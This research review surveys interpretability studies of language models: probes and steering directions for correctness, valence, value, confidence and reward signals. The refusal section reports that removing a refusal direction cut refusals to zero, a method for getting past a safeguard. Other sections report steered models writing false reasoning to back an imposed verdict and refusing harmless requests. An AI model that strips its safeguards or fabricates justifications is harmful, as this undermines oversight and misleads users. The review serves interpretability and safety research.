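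They also present two experiments as causal evidence. In one, they erased the correctness direction from stored activations, and the probe's performance fell to chance. In the other, they swapped a few dimensions between the activations for right and wrong answers, which changed a classifier's predictions. These experiments show which information in the activations a classifier uses, but they don't test whether the language model needs that information to write, because the model never ran with the altered activations.

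Cho and colleagues' probe also complicates Lu's conclusion. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2-7B's judgements of whether answers were right had an AUC of 0.48, while a detector based on its activations reached 0.93. On three ordinary question sets, the two performed about equally well. So for common misconceptions, the activations seem to contain a signal of correctness that the model's judgements don't reflect. But the detector may be responding to differences in style between right and wrong answers, which would fit the poor transfer from TruthfulQA to other datasets. Cho and colleagues tested paraphrases, but these only added openings like "Simply put" to the same answer. A classifier given only the text, like the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, would be a better test of whether style explains the result.

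Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided having to grade whole answers by measuring the probability of a single continuation. They gave a model the start of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", added a truth direction at the last token, and measured how the probability of "Latvia" changed compared with a random continuation. The average absolute effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the direction found by their own method and 0.16 for a simple difference of averages. Directions found by reading complete statements can therefore influence how a model completes one. However, because these averages ignore the direction of each change, they don't show how often steering towards truth made the right word more likely, and they would be above zero even if the true effect were zero.

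When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B, directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones. Steering with the general direction, which could identify true statements in every subject, made performance slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers. This result weighs against the idea that one truth signal guides everything the model does.

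The steering experiments are some evidence that a signal readable from finished statements can also affect what a model writes. They don't show that the same signal controls how the model judges answers, since none steered a model along the same direction both while it wrote answers and while it judged them.

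## Directions that change both verdicts and written text

Several groups have found directions that affect both verdicts and writing. In the writing, these directions mostly change which side the model argues for, whether it reconsiders, and how much it explains. There is much less evidence that they make the writing more correct.

### One axis for what is good and what is true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, started from opinions. They gave Qwen2.5-14B statements like "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked it to choose A for support or B for opposition. In a second version, the model rated its support from 0 to 9. The researchers recorded the residual stream h at the last token of each prompt, just before the verdict, and looked for the direction along which it varied most:

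v = the unit vector that maximises Var(h·v)

This direction is called the first principal component. Finding it requires no labels, but the researchers used 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often, so the verdict was likely to be a major source of variation. At layer 28 of 48, the direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and the statements' scores along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices.

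They then repeated the procedure while the model judged whether words like "gain" and "loss" were positive, and whether claims like "'a' comes before 'b'" were right. For the alphabet claims, scores along the opinion direction and the new direction correlated at 0.995. Lu, Song and Wang conclude that what a model considers good and what it accepts as true lie along one axis, which they call the valence-assent axis.

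The directions are less alike than one might expect from this correlation. Their cosine similarity is 0.640, an angle of about 50 degrees. The correlation between scores is the same measure as Ying and colleagues' variance-weighted similarity. When a model is about to answer "right" or "wrong", its activations probably vary mainly with which answer it will give, so almost any two directions that separate the answers would give highly correlated scores. Still, 0.640 is far above the similarity of random directions, and the opinion direction separates "right" from "wrong".

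The table shows the results for the alphabet claims in all eight models. The two AUC columns measure how well scores along the axis predict the model's own answer and the true answer.

| Model | Correlation of scores | Similarity of directions | AUC, own answer | AUC, truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
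| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models, the scores predict the model's own answer better than they predict the truth. Lu, Song and Wang take this to mean that the axis reflects a model's confidence rather than correctness, which fits the self-judgement signal in correctness probes. But the axis can contain more information about the truth than the verdicts do. Mistral 7B answered barely better than chance, yet its scores ranked a true claim above a false one 89% of the time. This can happen if a model gives nearly every claim the same answer while its activations still differ between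 true and false claims.

Steering along the opinion direction also changed verdicts in other tasks. In all eight models, it made ratings of news headlines more positive or more negative, with regression coefficients of 0.54 to 0.91. These coefficients appear to be standardised, because evenly spaced steering strengths from −1 to 1 can't give a slope above about 0.7 for a response between 0 and 1. If so, they measure how consistently steering moved the verdicts rather than how far.

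A simpler explanation for some of these effects may be that the axis favours approving words even when there is nothing to approve. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B pairs of words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", in a prompt with no claim to assess. Steering strongly affected which word the model chose (coefficient 0.795) but had no clear effect on neutral pairs like "apple" and "banana" (0.03). In the other tasks, approval always corresponded to a high number, a fixed letter or a word like "right". As with the Latent Evaluator, reversing the scale would help separate steering's effect on approval from its effect on these outputs.

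### Arguments that fit the verdict

Lu, Song and Wang then asked models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One task used 30 pairs of words, with claims such as "'name' comes before 'none' in alphabetical order". Another used 30 yes/no questions about common misconceptions. A separate model, DeepSeek R1, graded whether the reasoning was factually right and whether it supported the verdict.

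Steering Qwen2.5-14B away from the right answer often led it to write false reasoning that supported the wrong one. For example, it justified the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h". Each unit of steering against the truth multiplied the odds of this kind of answer, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11 in the alphabet task and 19 in the factual one. On the factual questions, this error became more common in all eight models.

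Steering also affected longer arguments. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-14B to critically evaluate 30 statements such as "Aliens have visited Earth". As they increased the steering, both its reasoning and its conclusion moved from opposition towards support. With the strongest steering against the statements, 66.7% of the arguments still counted as sound, compared with 36.7% with the strongest steering in favour. A model can often argue for an imposed position by choosing which true facts to include.

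Lu, Song and Wang describe this as the axis making reasoning subordinate to the verdict. But they steered every token, so the model may have written reasoning to fit a verdict it had already reached internally, or the steering may have changed the reasoning and the verdict separately. In the main format, the model wrote the reasoning first, so it couldn't have been justifying a verdict it had already written. False but consistent reasoning also became more common when the model had to answer first.

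A general tendency to agree doesn't fully explain these results. On a question about toads and frogs, steering towards "No" made the model emphasise the differences between the animals, while steering towards "Yes" made it emphasise how they are related. If steering towards "No" had only made the model less agreeable, it might have doubted its own sentences rather than argued against the claim. The axis therefore seems to affect the model's position on the claim.

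However, steering sometimes changed the verdict but left the reasoning intact. Steering against the truth also made true reasoning followed by a contradictory verdict more likely, multiplying the odds by about 8 in the alphabet task and 15 in the factual one.

Adding a direction for the answer "yes" can also make a model write false reasoning. In one example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), adding such a direction while a model reasoned about a sports question changed its final answer, and the model supported the new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. So a model writing arguments that fit an imposed verdict doesn't by itself show that it has a general axis for what is good and true.

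To find out whether the change in text causes the change in verdicts, researchers could separate the effect of the written words from that of the hidden activations. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did this in a different setting. They had seven open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, describe two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They steered the models along a direction for positive or negative feelings only during the turns about one place, then switched the steering off and asked the models which place they would continue in.

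The descriptions written under steering influenced the choice even when the model reread them without steering. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the text identical and steered each model only while it processed the turns about one place, which changed the later choice in five of the seven models. Researchers could apply the same method to the valence-assent axis. They would compare the verdicts a model gives after reading, without steering, reasoning that was written under steering with the verdicts it gives when steered while reading ordinary reasoning.

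Lu, Song and Wang expect the axis to have little influence when the model doesn't have to take a position, as in "3 + 8 = ?", but their experiments don't test this. The writing they steered was part of an evaluation, which limits what they can establish about generation in general. A model could use this axis to argue for its verdicts and compute its ordinary answers without it.

### A value axis from a guessing game

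In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether a model represents the value of its current course, meaning the chance that the model will achieve its goal. Such a signal would also apply to ordinary problem-solving. Their main experiments use Qwen3-8B.

The researchers built the axis from 300 conversations in which a player has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The player rewrites a paragraph and receives +1 if the new version follows the rule and −1 if it doesn't, with up to five attempts. After a few paragraphs, the player discovers the rule and follows it from then on. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns so that the researchers could control when the player discovered the rule, and Qwen3-8B only read the conversations.

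Suppose the player has discovered the dash rule and writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Before the dash, the sentence doesn't yet satisfy the rule. After it, success is assured, although the player hasn't received the +1. The axis is the difference between the average activations after and before that point, averaged over the set of conversations C:

v = (1/|C|) Σ_c (mean of h after the rule is satisfied − mean of h before)

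On conversations with 25 new rules, the axis at layers 21 and 22 distinguished tokens after the dash from tokens before it with an AUC above 0.95. But tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that represented only position could do well on this test. A stricter test would compare the same tokens in two conversations, one where the dash satisfies the rule and one where it doesn't.

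Scores along the axis also varied with success in settings where position is a less likely explanation. After Qwen3-8B attempted problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, Jiang and colleagues asked whether it thought its answer was correct. Activations on "yes" scored higher than activations on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, "no" scored higher, so the axis doesn't just represent the word "yes". Scores also dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach.

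Results from programming problems suggest that the axis measures more than correctness. The researchers compared correct solutions with altered versions that Qwen3-8B read as if it had written them. Shuffling the lines lowered the scores most (d = 1.05, where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations). Replacing the variable names with single letters had the next largest effect (d = 0.69), a larger effect than adding logical bugs or syntax errors had. Renaming variables makes a program harder to read but doesn't stop it from working.

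The scores also varied between requests before the model had written anything. In a large collection of user prompts, they were lowest for questions such as "is Taiwan China?" and highest for requests to extract a particular figure from a passage. The base model, which hadn't been trained to be an assistant, didn't show this pattern. The pattern is easier to explain if the axis represents how confident the model is that it will complete the request well than if it represents whether a particular text is correct.

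### Steering the verdict and the solution

Jiang and colleagues then steered along the axis at layer 21. They gave 400 partial solutions to AIME problems to Qwen3-8B and asked it whether each would reach the right answer. The model said "yes" more often when steered towards high value and less often when steered towards low value. These effects reversed when they inverted the question.

The same direction affected how the model wrote its own solutions. The model backtracked in a smaller share of solutions when steered towards high value and in a larger share when steered towards low value. On 225 programming problems, high-value steering produced fewer lines of code, fewer comments and fewer type hints (notes about the kind of data a function expects). Low-value steering produced longer programs with rambling comments.

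This is some of the clearest evidence that a single direction can influence both verdicts and writing, because the researchers tested both in the same model, at the same layer, on related problems. Steering the opposite way also had opposite effects, which general disruption wouldn't explain. But they didn't try removing the direction, so it isn't clear how much the model normally depends on it.

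### Training a preference for one word

If the axis represents expected success, rewarding a behaviour should raise its value on the axis. Jiang and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five.

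On new lists, the models chose the trained word 27% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. The researchers also inserted each option as the model's answer and compared the scores along the value axis. The trained word had the highest score in 21% of cases before training and 36.2% afterwards. This increase appeared in 44 of the 50 models, although nothing in the training referred to the axis.

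The values changed much less than the behaviour did. After training, the models nearly always chose the preferred word, but in most cases another word still had the highest value. So the axis can't be the only thing that determines the choice, and the training may have changed the choice through something other than the axis.

The trained word's score also rose outside lists of choices. In an ordinary sentence attributed to the model, it rose about 25 times as much as the scores of control words. When the researchers asked 20 of the models to include their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints, which didn't happen with control words.

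Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it. This fits the value explanation, since steering towards low value had a similar effect. The preferred word could instead have made models terse because they had trained on one-word answers containing it, but this explanation fits less well because the avoided word had also appeared in one-word answers.

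### Raising the value of an option doesn't make the model choose it

Jiang and colleagues steered the original model on ten words in users' lists, but this didn't make the model choose those words more often. It chose the steered word about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. If the axis represented the quality of any text, including options that someone else offers, raising the value of a listed word such as "accordion" should have made the model choose it more often.

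Jiang and colleagues found that, in ten of the trained models, when the preferred word appeared in the model's answer, it had the highest value in 24.1% of cases before DPO and 35.9% afterwards. When the word appeared in the user's message, the share rose only from 19.3% to 20.2%. They conclude that the axis represents the assistant's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is.

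The axis can influence a model's verdict on its own partial solution without being the signal the model uses to compare two answers in a prompt. This distinction matters for whether writing and judging share representations, because judges often assess text that someone else wrote. To test whether the model uses the axis for such comparisons, researchers could steer the value of one answer in a judging prompt and measure which answer the model prefers.

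The null result depends on how the researchers built the axis. They also tested a "boundary" axis, built from the same game by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule with the next one, written after the first +1. When they steered a word in the user's list along this axis, the chance that the model chose it rose from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest this axis represents how likely something is to earn approval. The two axes also came from slightly different layers (21 and 19), which might explain part of the difference.

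In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction with a much larger effect on choices. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to do, and used these choices to score each task. They trained a probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of each task's prompt.

When the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%, and a random direction had no effect. The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on preferences between tasks. This is separate evidence for a link between what a model prefers and what it accepts as true.

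However, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on positive and negative states in language models, notes that steering had no effect on choices in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.87 respectively.

Models seem to have at least two kinds of evaluative signal, one for the options they are choosing between and another for their own progress. The value axis looks more like the second, which would explain why it affects both a solution in progress and the model's verdict on that solution, but not the choice between words in a user's list.

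### Persistence or correctness

Jiang and colleagues measured how steering affected backtracking and explanation, but not whether it helped the model solve more problems, so it's unclear whether a model that backtracks less is right more often or just commits to its first idea.

One example shows that steering can change a model's confidence without changing whether its answer is correct. The problem asks for a program that decides whether one string can be turned into another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. Low-value steering produced a program with a long comment justifying the method, while high-value steering produced one with no comments or type hints. Both programs, and the unsteered one, are wrong because they return False for "ba" and "ab", although sorting "ba" gives "ab".

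Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, also measured accuracy. They studied Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models often keep checking after they have reached an answer. They proposed an answer about eight times per solution on average, but about 87% of their solutions contained only one distinct answer.

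The researchers stopped the models after these proposals and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. The confidence direction is the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. For comparison, the researchers built a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones, which the models usually went on to question.

The table shows how much each direction could change the two outputs, measured as the difference between their values under positive and negative steering. Backtracking is the probability that the next word after a proposal is a word like "Wait" or "But".

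| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability | Stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction, which came from a verdict, affected backtracking about as much as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose. The commitment direction had much less effect on stated confidence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

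One plausible explanation is that the model's assessment of its answer helps determine whether it continues reasoning, while the commitment direction acts closer to the output. When Cheng and colleagues passed the directions through the models' output layers, the confidence direction in Olmo 3 32B corresponded to words like "flawless" and "questionable". The commitment direction corresponded to words like "However" and to the start of the marker that ends the reasoning. Pushing the model towards "However" could make it continue reasoning without changing its assessment of the answer.

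Steering towards confidence made solutions shorter but not more accurate. Weak steering from the first token shortened solutions by 8.4 to 20.0% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest drop on a single test was for Olmo 3 32B on AIME problems, from 80.8% to 75.8%, apparently a difference of six answers out of 120. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering reduced or eliminated the loss in average accuracy but saved fewer tokens.

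These results suggest that steering changed how long the model kept checking its answer rather than whether the answer was correct. The small loss of accuracy makes sense if most of the repeated checks weren't changing the answer. Doubt is more useful early in a hard problem, when a model with artificially high confidence may continue with a mistake it would otherwise have corrected.

### Assessing a request and declining it

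Research on harmful requests provides a contrasting case, in which a model's assessment and the behaviour it should guide can diverge. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models use one signal to represent the harmfulness of a request, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and another to represent refusal. Here the model assesses the user's request rather than an answer, and the behaviour is only whether it declines.

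Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that separate the request from the reply. The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were more like those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they were more like those for other accepted requests. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations were first more like those for other harmless requests, then more like those for other refused requests.

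The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affected both the model's assessment and its behaviour, while the refusal direction produced refusals without making the model call the request harmful. The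 confidence and commitment directions showed a similar one-way pattern.

The second half of this result is harder to interpret because "No" means that the request is harmless but is also a natural way to begin a refusal. In a discussion of the blog version, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers said that the refusal direction may work by directly producing words with a negative meaning. This fits another of their examples, where steering along the refusal direction changed the verdict on a bomb request from "Certainly" to "No". The verdict on the cake may therefore have stayed "No" because steering pushed the model towards that word, rather than because its judgement was intact. A better test would use neutral labels that swap meanings between prompts.

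Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether refusal and moral judgement are similarly separate by removing the refusal direction instead of adding it. In OLMo-3-7B, this reduced refusals from 25% to zero but changed accuracy on moral judgements by only about 2 percentage points.

Removing the refusal direction had a different effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where it lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions left accuracy at 74.7%. Yet the directions for refusing and for moral judgement had a cosine similarity of 0.08 in Llama, slightly lower than the 0.10 in OLMo. The angle between the directions therefore poorly predicted whether damaging one ability would affect the other.

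## Reward signals inside language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the reward is a number computed outside the network. The training program uses it to adjust the weights, but the model never receives it as input. The model might still learn to predict the reward while it writes. It would then be evaluating its own work, and it could use the same prediction when asked to judge an answer. The value axis from the guessing game is one candidate for such a prediction. Other researchers have looked for predictions of reward in individual coordinates of the residual stream and in the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model.

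### Temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures how much a single step changed the value, or expected future reward:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is any reward received at the step, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for answering 17 to the problem about Leo's apples, and γ is 1. The values in this example are invented.

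| Step | What the model writes | Value before | Value or reward after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Half of 20 is 10." | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | "10 + 12 = 32." | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | "No, that's 22, and 22 − 5 = 17." | 0.3 | 1 (reward) | +0.7 |

The errors add up to 0.2, the difference between the final reward and the initial value of 0.8. The value estimates whether the solution will succeed, and the TD error shows which steps helped or hurt.

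A learner can also use the error to correct its estimates, with the rule V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the state before the wrong sum falls from 0.9 to 0.84. The learner can do this as soon as it sees the wrong sum, without waiting for the final answer. Some dopamine-releasing neurons in animals behave similarly, becoming more active after an unexpected reward and less active when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

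### Early searches

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained small models on feedback and then used probes to try to predict that feedback from the models' activations. In one task, the reward depended on how positive the model's words were, according to a published list of ratings. The probes usually predicted the sign of a word's rating correctly, but their predictions were almost unrelated to its size, with rank correlations of 0.02 to 0.09. Some predictions also had the wrong sign, such as one probe's −0.81 for "precious", which is rated 2.7 on the list.

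In two other tasks, the researchers trained models to prefer either helpful or toxic answers. Probes distinguished rewarded text from penalised text with at least 99.8% accuracy. But toxic and polite replies differ in content, so a model without this training would probably represent them differently too. Removing features related to the word-rating task lowered the average reward only slightly in two models, from 2.07 to 1.96 and from 1.95 to 1.69, and not at all in a third.

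Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal difference (TD) errors in Llama 3 70B while it learned a game from its prompt. In each round, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features, to compare the model's activations with the TD errors of a simple learning algorithm playing the same game. One feature at block 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Setting that feature to zero made the model play significantly worse.

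As a control, they set the feature with the lowest correlation to zero, and the model's choices stayed as consistent with the learning algorithm as before. This is a weak control, because a feature unrelated to the game may hardly be active during it.

The rewards were also written in the prompt, so the model had to track scores but not judge whether anything was done well. Another experiment had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Its features again matched TD errors, this time for predictions about which points would follow. A feature that behaves like a TD error may therefore reflect prediction in general rather than reward.

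### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched for signals of value and temporal-difference (TD) error in models as they solved ordinary problems. They motivate the search with the relation between a soft-optimal policy and value, although that relation doesn't require a policy to represent value. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, not a unit inside an MLP layer.

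To find value neurons, the researchers had a model solve problems and trained a small neural network, the value probe, on the activations from one layer. The probe was trained to minimise the squared temporal-difference (TD) errors of its predictions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The researchers then ranked the activation coordinates by the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights on each, and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. The probe predicted success about as well with 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. In a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, 1% is about 36 coordinates.

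The predictions were moderately accurate. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons predicted whether it would succeed with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Predicting from question length alone gave an AUC of 0.62, and in the smallest model it outperformed the value neurons on both benchmarks. The 0.67 average was also obtained by choosing the best number of coordinates in each case. At the end of a finished solution, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

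To look for dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues estimated the TD error for each paragraph of a solution. They had the model continue several times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it succeeded. If 3 of 10 continuations succeeded from the point just before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeeded from the point just after it, the TD error would be about +0.5. They kept only paragraphs with an error above +0.3 or below -0.3, trained a second probe to predict the error, and ranked the coordinates as before.

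Again, a small set of coordinates was enough, but the signal was weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers, and 0.15 when the researchers included smaller errors. In a few example solutions, the activity of one coordinate in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The correlations are better evidence of how reliable the signal is than these examples.

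The dopamine probe's signal is weak but can still be useful. The researchers had three models generate four candidates at each paragraph break and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they kept a candidate at random and 67.3% when they used the model's estimate of the chance that each candidate was right. The activations therefore contained information that could improve the writing. But an outside program read it and made the choice, so this doesn't show that the model uses it when writing on its own.

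### Zeroing 1% of a layer

To test whether the model depends on the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. The last column is for coordinates they selected the same way, but with a probe trained to predict the next token.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Next-token neurons zeroed |
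|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

When the researchers zeroed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions, which are large drops for so few neurons. The damage seems to be selective, since accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed much less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

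However, zeroing did the least damage to mathematics at layer 2. Xu and colleagues don't report factual recall for layer 5, where zeroing left the model hardly able to solve anything. If recall collapsed there too, the most likely explanation would be general damage to the model.

The tasks also differ in length. A mathematical solution can take hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer may take only a few, and one bad token can ruin a solution. If the damage caused a ruinous mistake once in every 500 tokens on average, it would ruin about 63% of 500-token solutions but only about 1% of five-token answers. Testing a long task that requires no problem-solving, such as copying a passage, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning.

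Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different solutions might select different coordinates, and the value neurons overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. The overlap matters because zeroing a very large activation can disrupt every computation that uses it, while zeroing one that is normally close to zero changes little. A random 1% of coordinates will include few of the large ones, so it is a weak baseline.

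The researchers added controls for this overlap in layer 2. Zeroing coordinates with "massive" activations left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0%, and zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate measurements of similarity between activations, lowered it to 65.8%. Neither did as much damage as zeroing the value neurons, so large activations are less likely to explain the whole effect. They still list the overlap as unresolved, and they thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

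The value neurons also seem to exist before reinforcement learning. About 16 of the top 36 coordinates (the top 1%) in the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B were also in the top 1% in each of two versions trained by reinforcement learning, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The intersection over union was 0.28 for one version and 0.29 for the other. But coordinates with large activations might also stay the same through this training, so that confound could explain some of the overlap.

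Even without these confounds, the damaged model's inability to solve problems wouldn't show that the neurons evaluate anything. Removing the representation of the numbers in a question would also ruin the solution, and a probe could use those numbers to predict success, because problems with larger numbers tend to be harder. Xu and colleagues measured what the damaged model wrote, but not how it judged solutions.

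A more informative experiment would swap the value neurons' activations between a problem the model is likely to solve and one it isn't. If these neurons carry an evaluation, the swap should change the model's stated confidence in both problems. If the model also uses that evaluation to write, the swap should affect decisions such as whether to start over, without disrupting its arithmetic. Zeroing the neurons can't distinguish these possibilities because it removes all the information they carry.

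### Training in a neutral maze

Researchers can give a model rewards and look at what changes, instead of looking for a signal that predicts reward. This is difficult with ordinary tasks, because rewarded text usually also differs from punished text in meaning. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) uses a task designed to avoid this problem.

The researchers trained several models to move through a grid of emoji chosen for their lack of good or bad associations. One emoji gave a reward, another gave a penalty, and a third gave a very small penalty. At each step, the model read its position and the four neighbouring emoji, then answered with N, E, S or W. The researchers call the rewarded emoji Gold and the penalized one Mold, but the models never saw these names.

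After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations on paths that ended on Gold and subtracted the average for other paths. They did the same for Mold. The resulting vectors were nearly opposite, which suggests that the model represents reward and punishment as two ends of one axis.

Some of this opposition comes from the way the vectors are built, since each average is subtracted from the other. If the averages for the three emoji were equally far apart and the two subtracted groups had equal weight, the vectors would have a cosine similarity of −0.5 even without training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, repeated the training with Qwen3-4B and measured the similarity in every layer. The lowest value was −0.573 before training and −0.948 afterwards, almost the same as the −0.947 that Han and colleagues had reported. Both were at layer 35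 of 36. Averaged over all layers, the similarity in the original study was only −0.210. Training does make the vectors more opposed, but they are nearly opposite only in part of the network.

Han and colleagues then steered models with these vectors on text unrelated to mazes. Adding the Mold vector made answers more negative in tone and produced loops of self-doubt, in which the model repeatedly interrupted sound reasoning with "Wait" and "Actually, no". It also made the model refuse more requests. The Gold vector had the opposite effects.

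The vectors also affected models' judgments of their own answers. When the researchers asked models whether their answers were correct, with "True" or "False" as the possible replies, the Mold vector lowered the probability of "True" and the Gold vector raised it. Since the Mold vector also favours words for failure and impossibility, part of this effect could come from the negative sense of the word "False". Reversing the question, as the value-axis experiments did, would test this.

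Han and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's running estimate of its success in pursuing its goals, which they call functional welfare. They don't claim that the model experiences anything. They also argue that the axis already existed and training made use of it, because vectors from the trained models had the same effects on models that had not been trained on the maze, including models with only pretraining.

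These results are good evidence that the later layers of an ordinary model already respond to the direction, but weaker evidence that the model uses it to estimate how well things are going. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. So the direction may have less to do with reward itself than with learning to prefer one outcome over another.

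### Steering a direction and removing it

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) surveys experiments on such representations and concludes that behaviour changes whenever researchers edit one directly. Most of that evidence comes from steering the representations rather than removing them. Li and colleagues tested both methods in their own maze.

In this maze, a gust of wind carries the player onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points, whatever the player does. In some runs, the player gets a message three moves ahead saying that the wind is coming and which tile it leads to. In matching runs, the same wind arrives without warning. The researchers averaged the activations after good outcomes and after bad outcomes separately, and took the difference between the two averages as their outcome direction. They mainly used Qwen3-4B, at first without training it on the maze.

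Although the player couldn't avoid the wind, a bad announcement changed about 41% of the model's moves before the wind arrived, and a good one changed about 24%. In runs without an announcement, the researchers then moved the model's activations along the outcome direction as far as a bad announcement normally would. This changed 3.8% of moves. Steering along random directions at right angles to the outcome direction changed at most 1%.

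The direction therefore had a real effect, but it was less than a tenth as large as the announcement's. When steering was increased to six times the natural size, it changed about 50% of moves, more than the announcement did. Studies that report only the effects of strong steering may thus overstate how much a direction matters in ordinary use.

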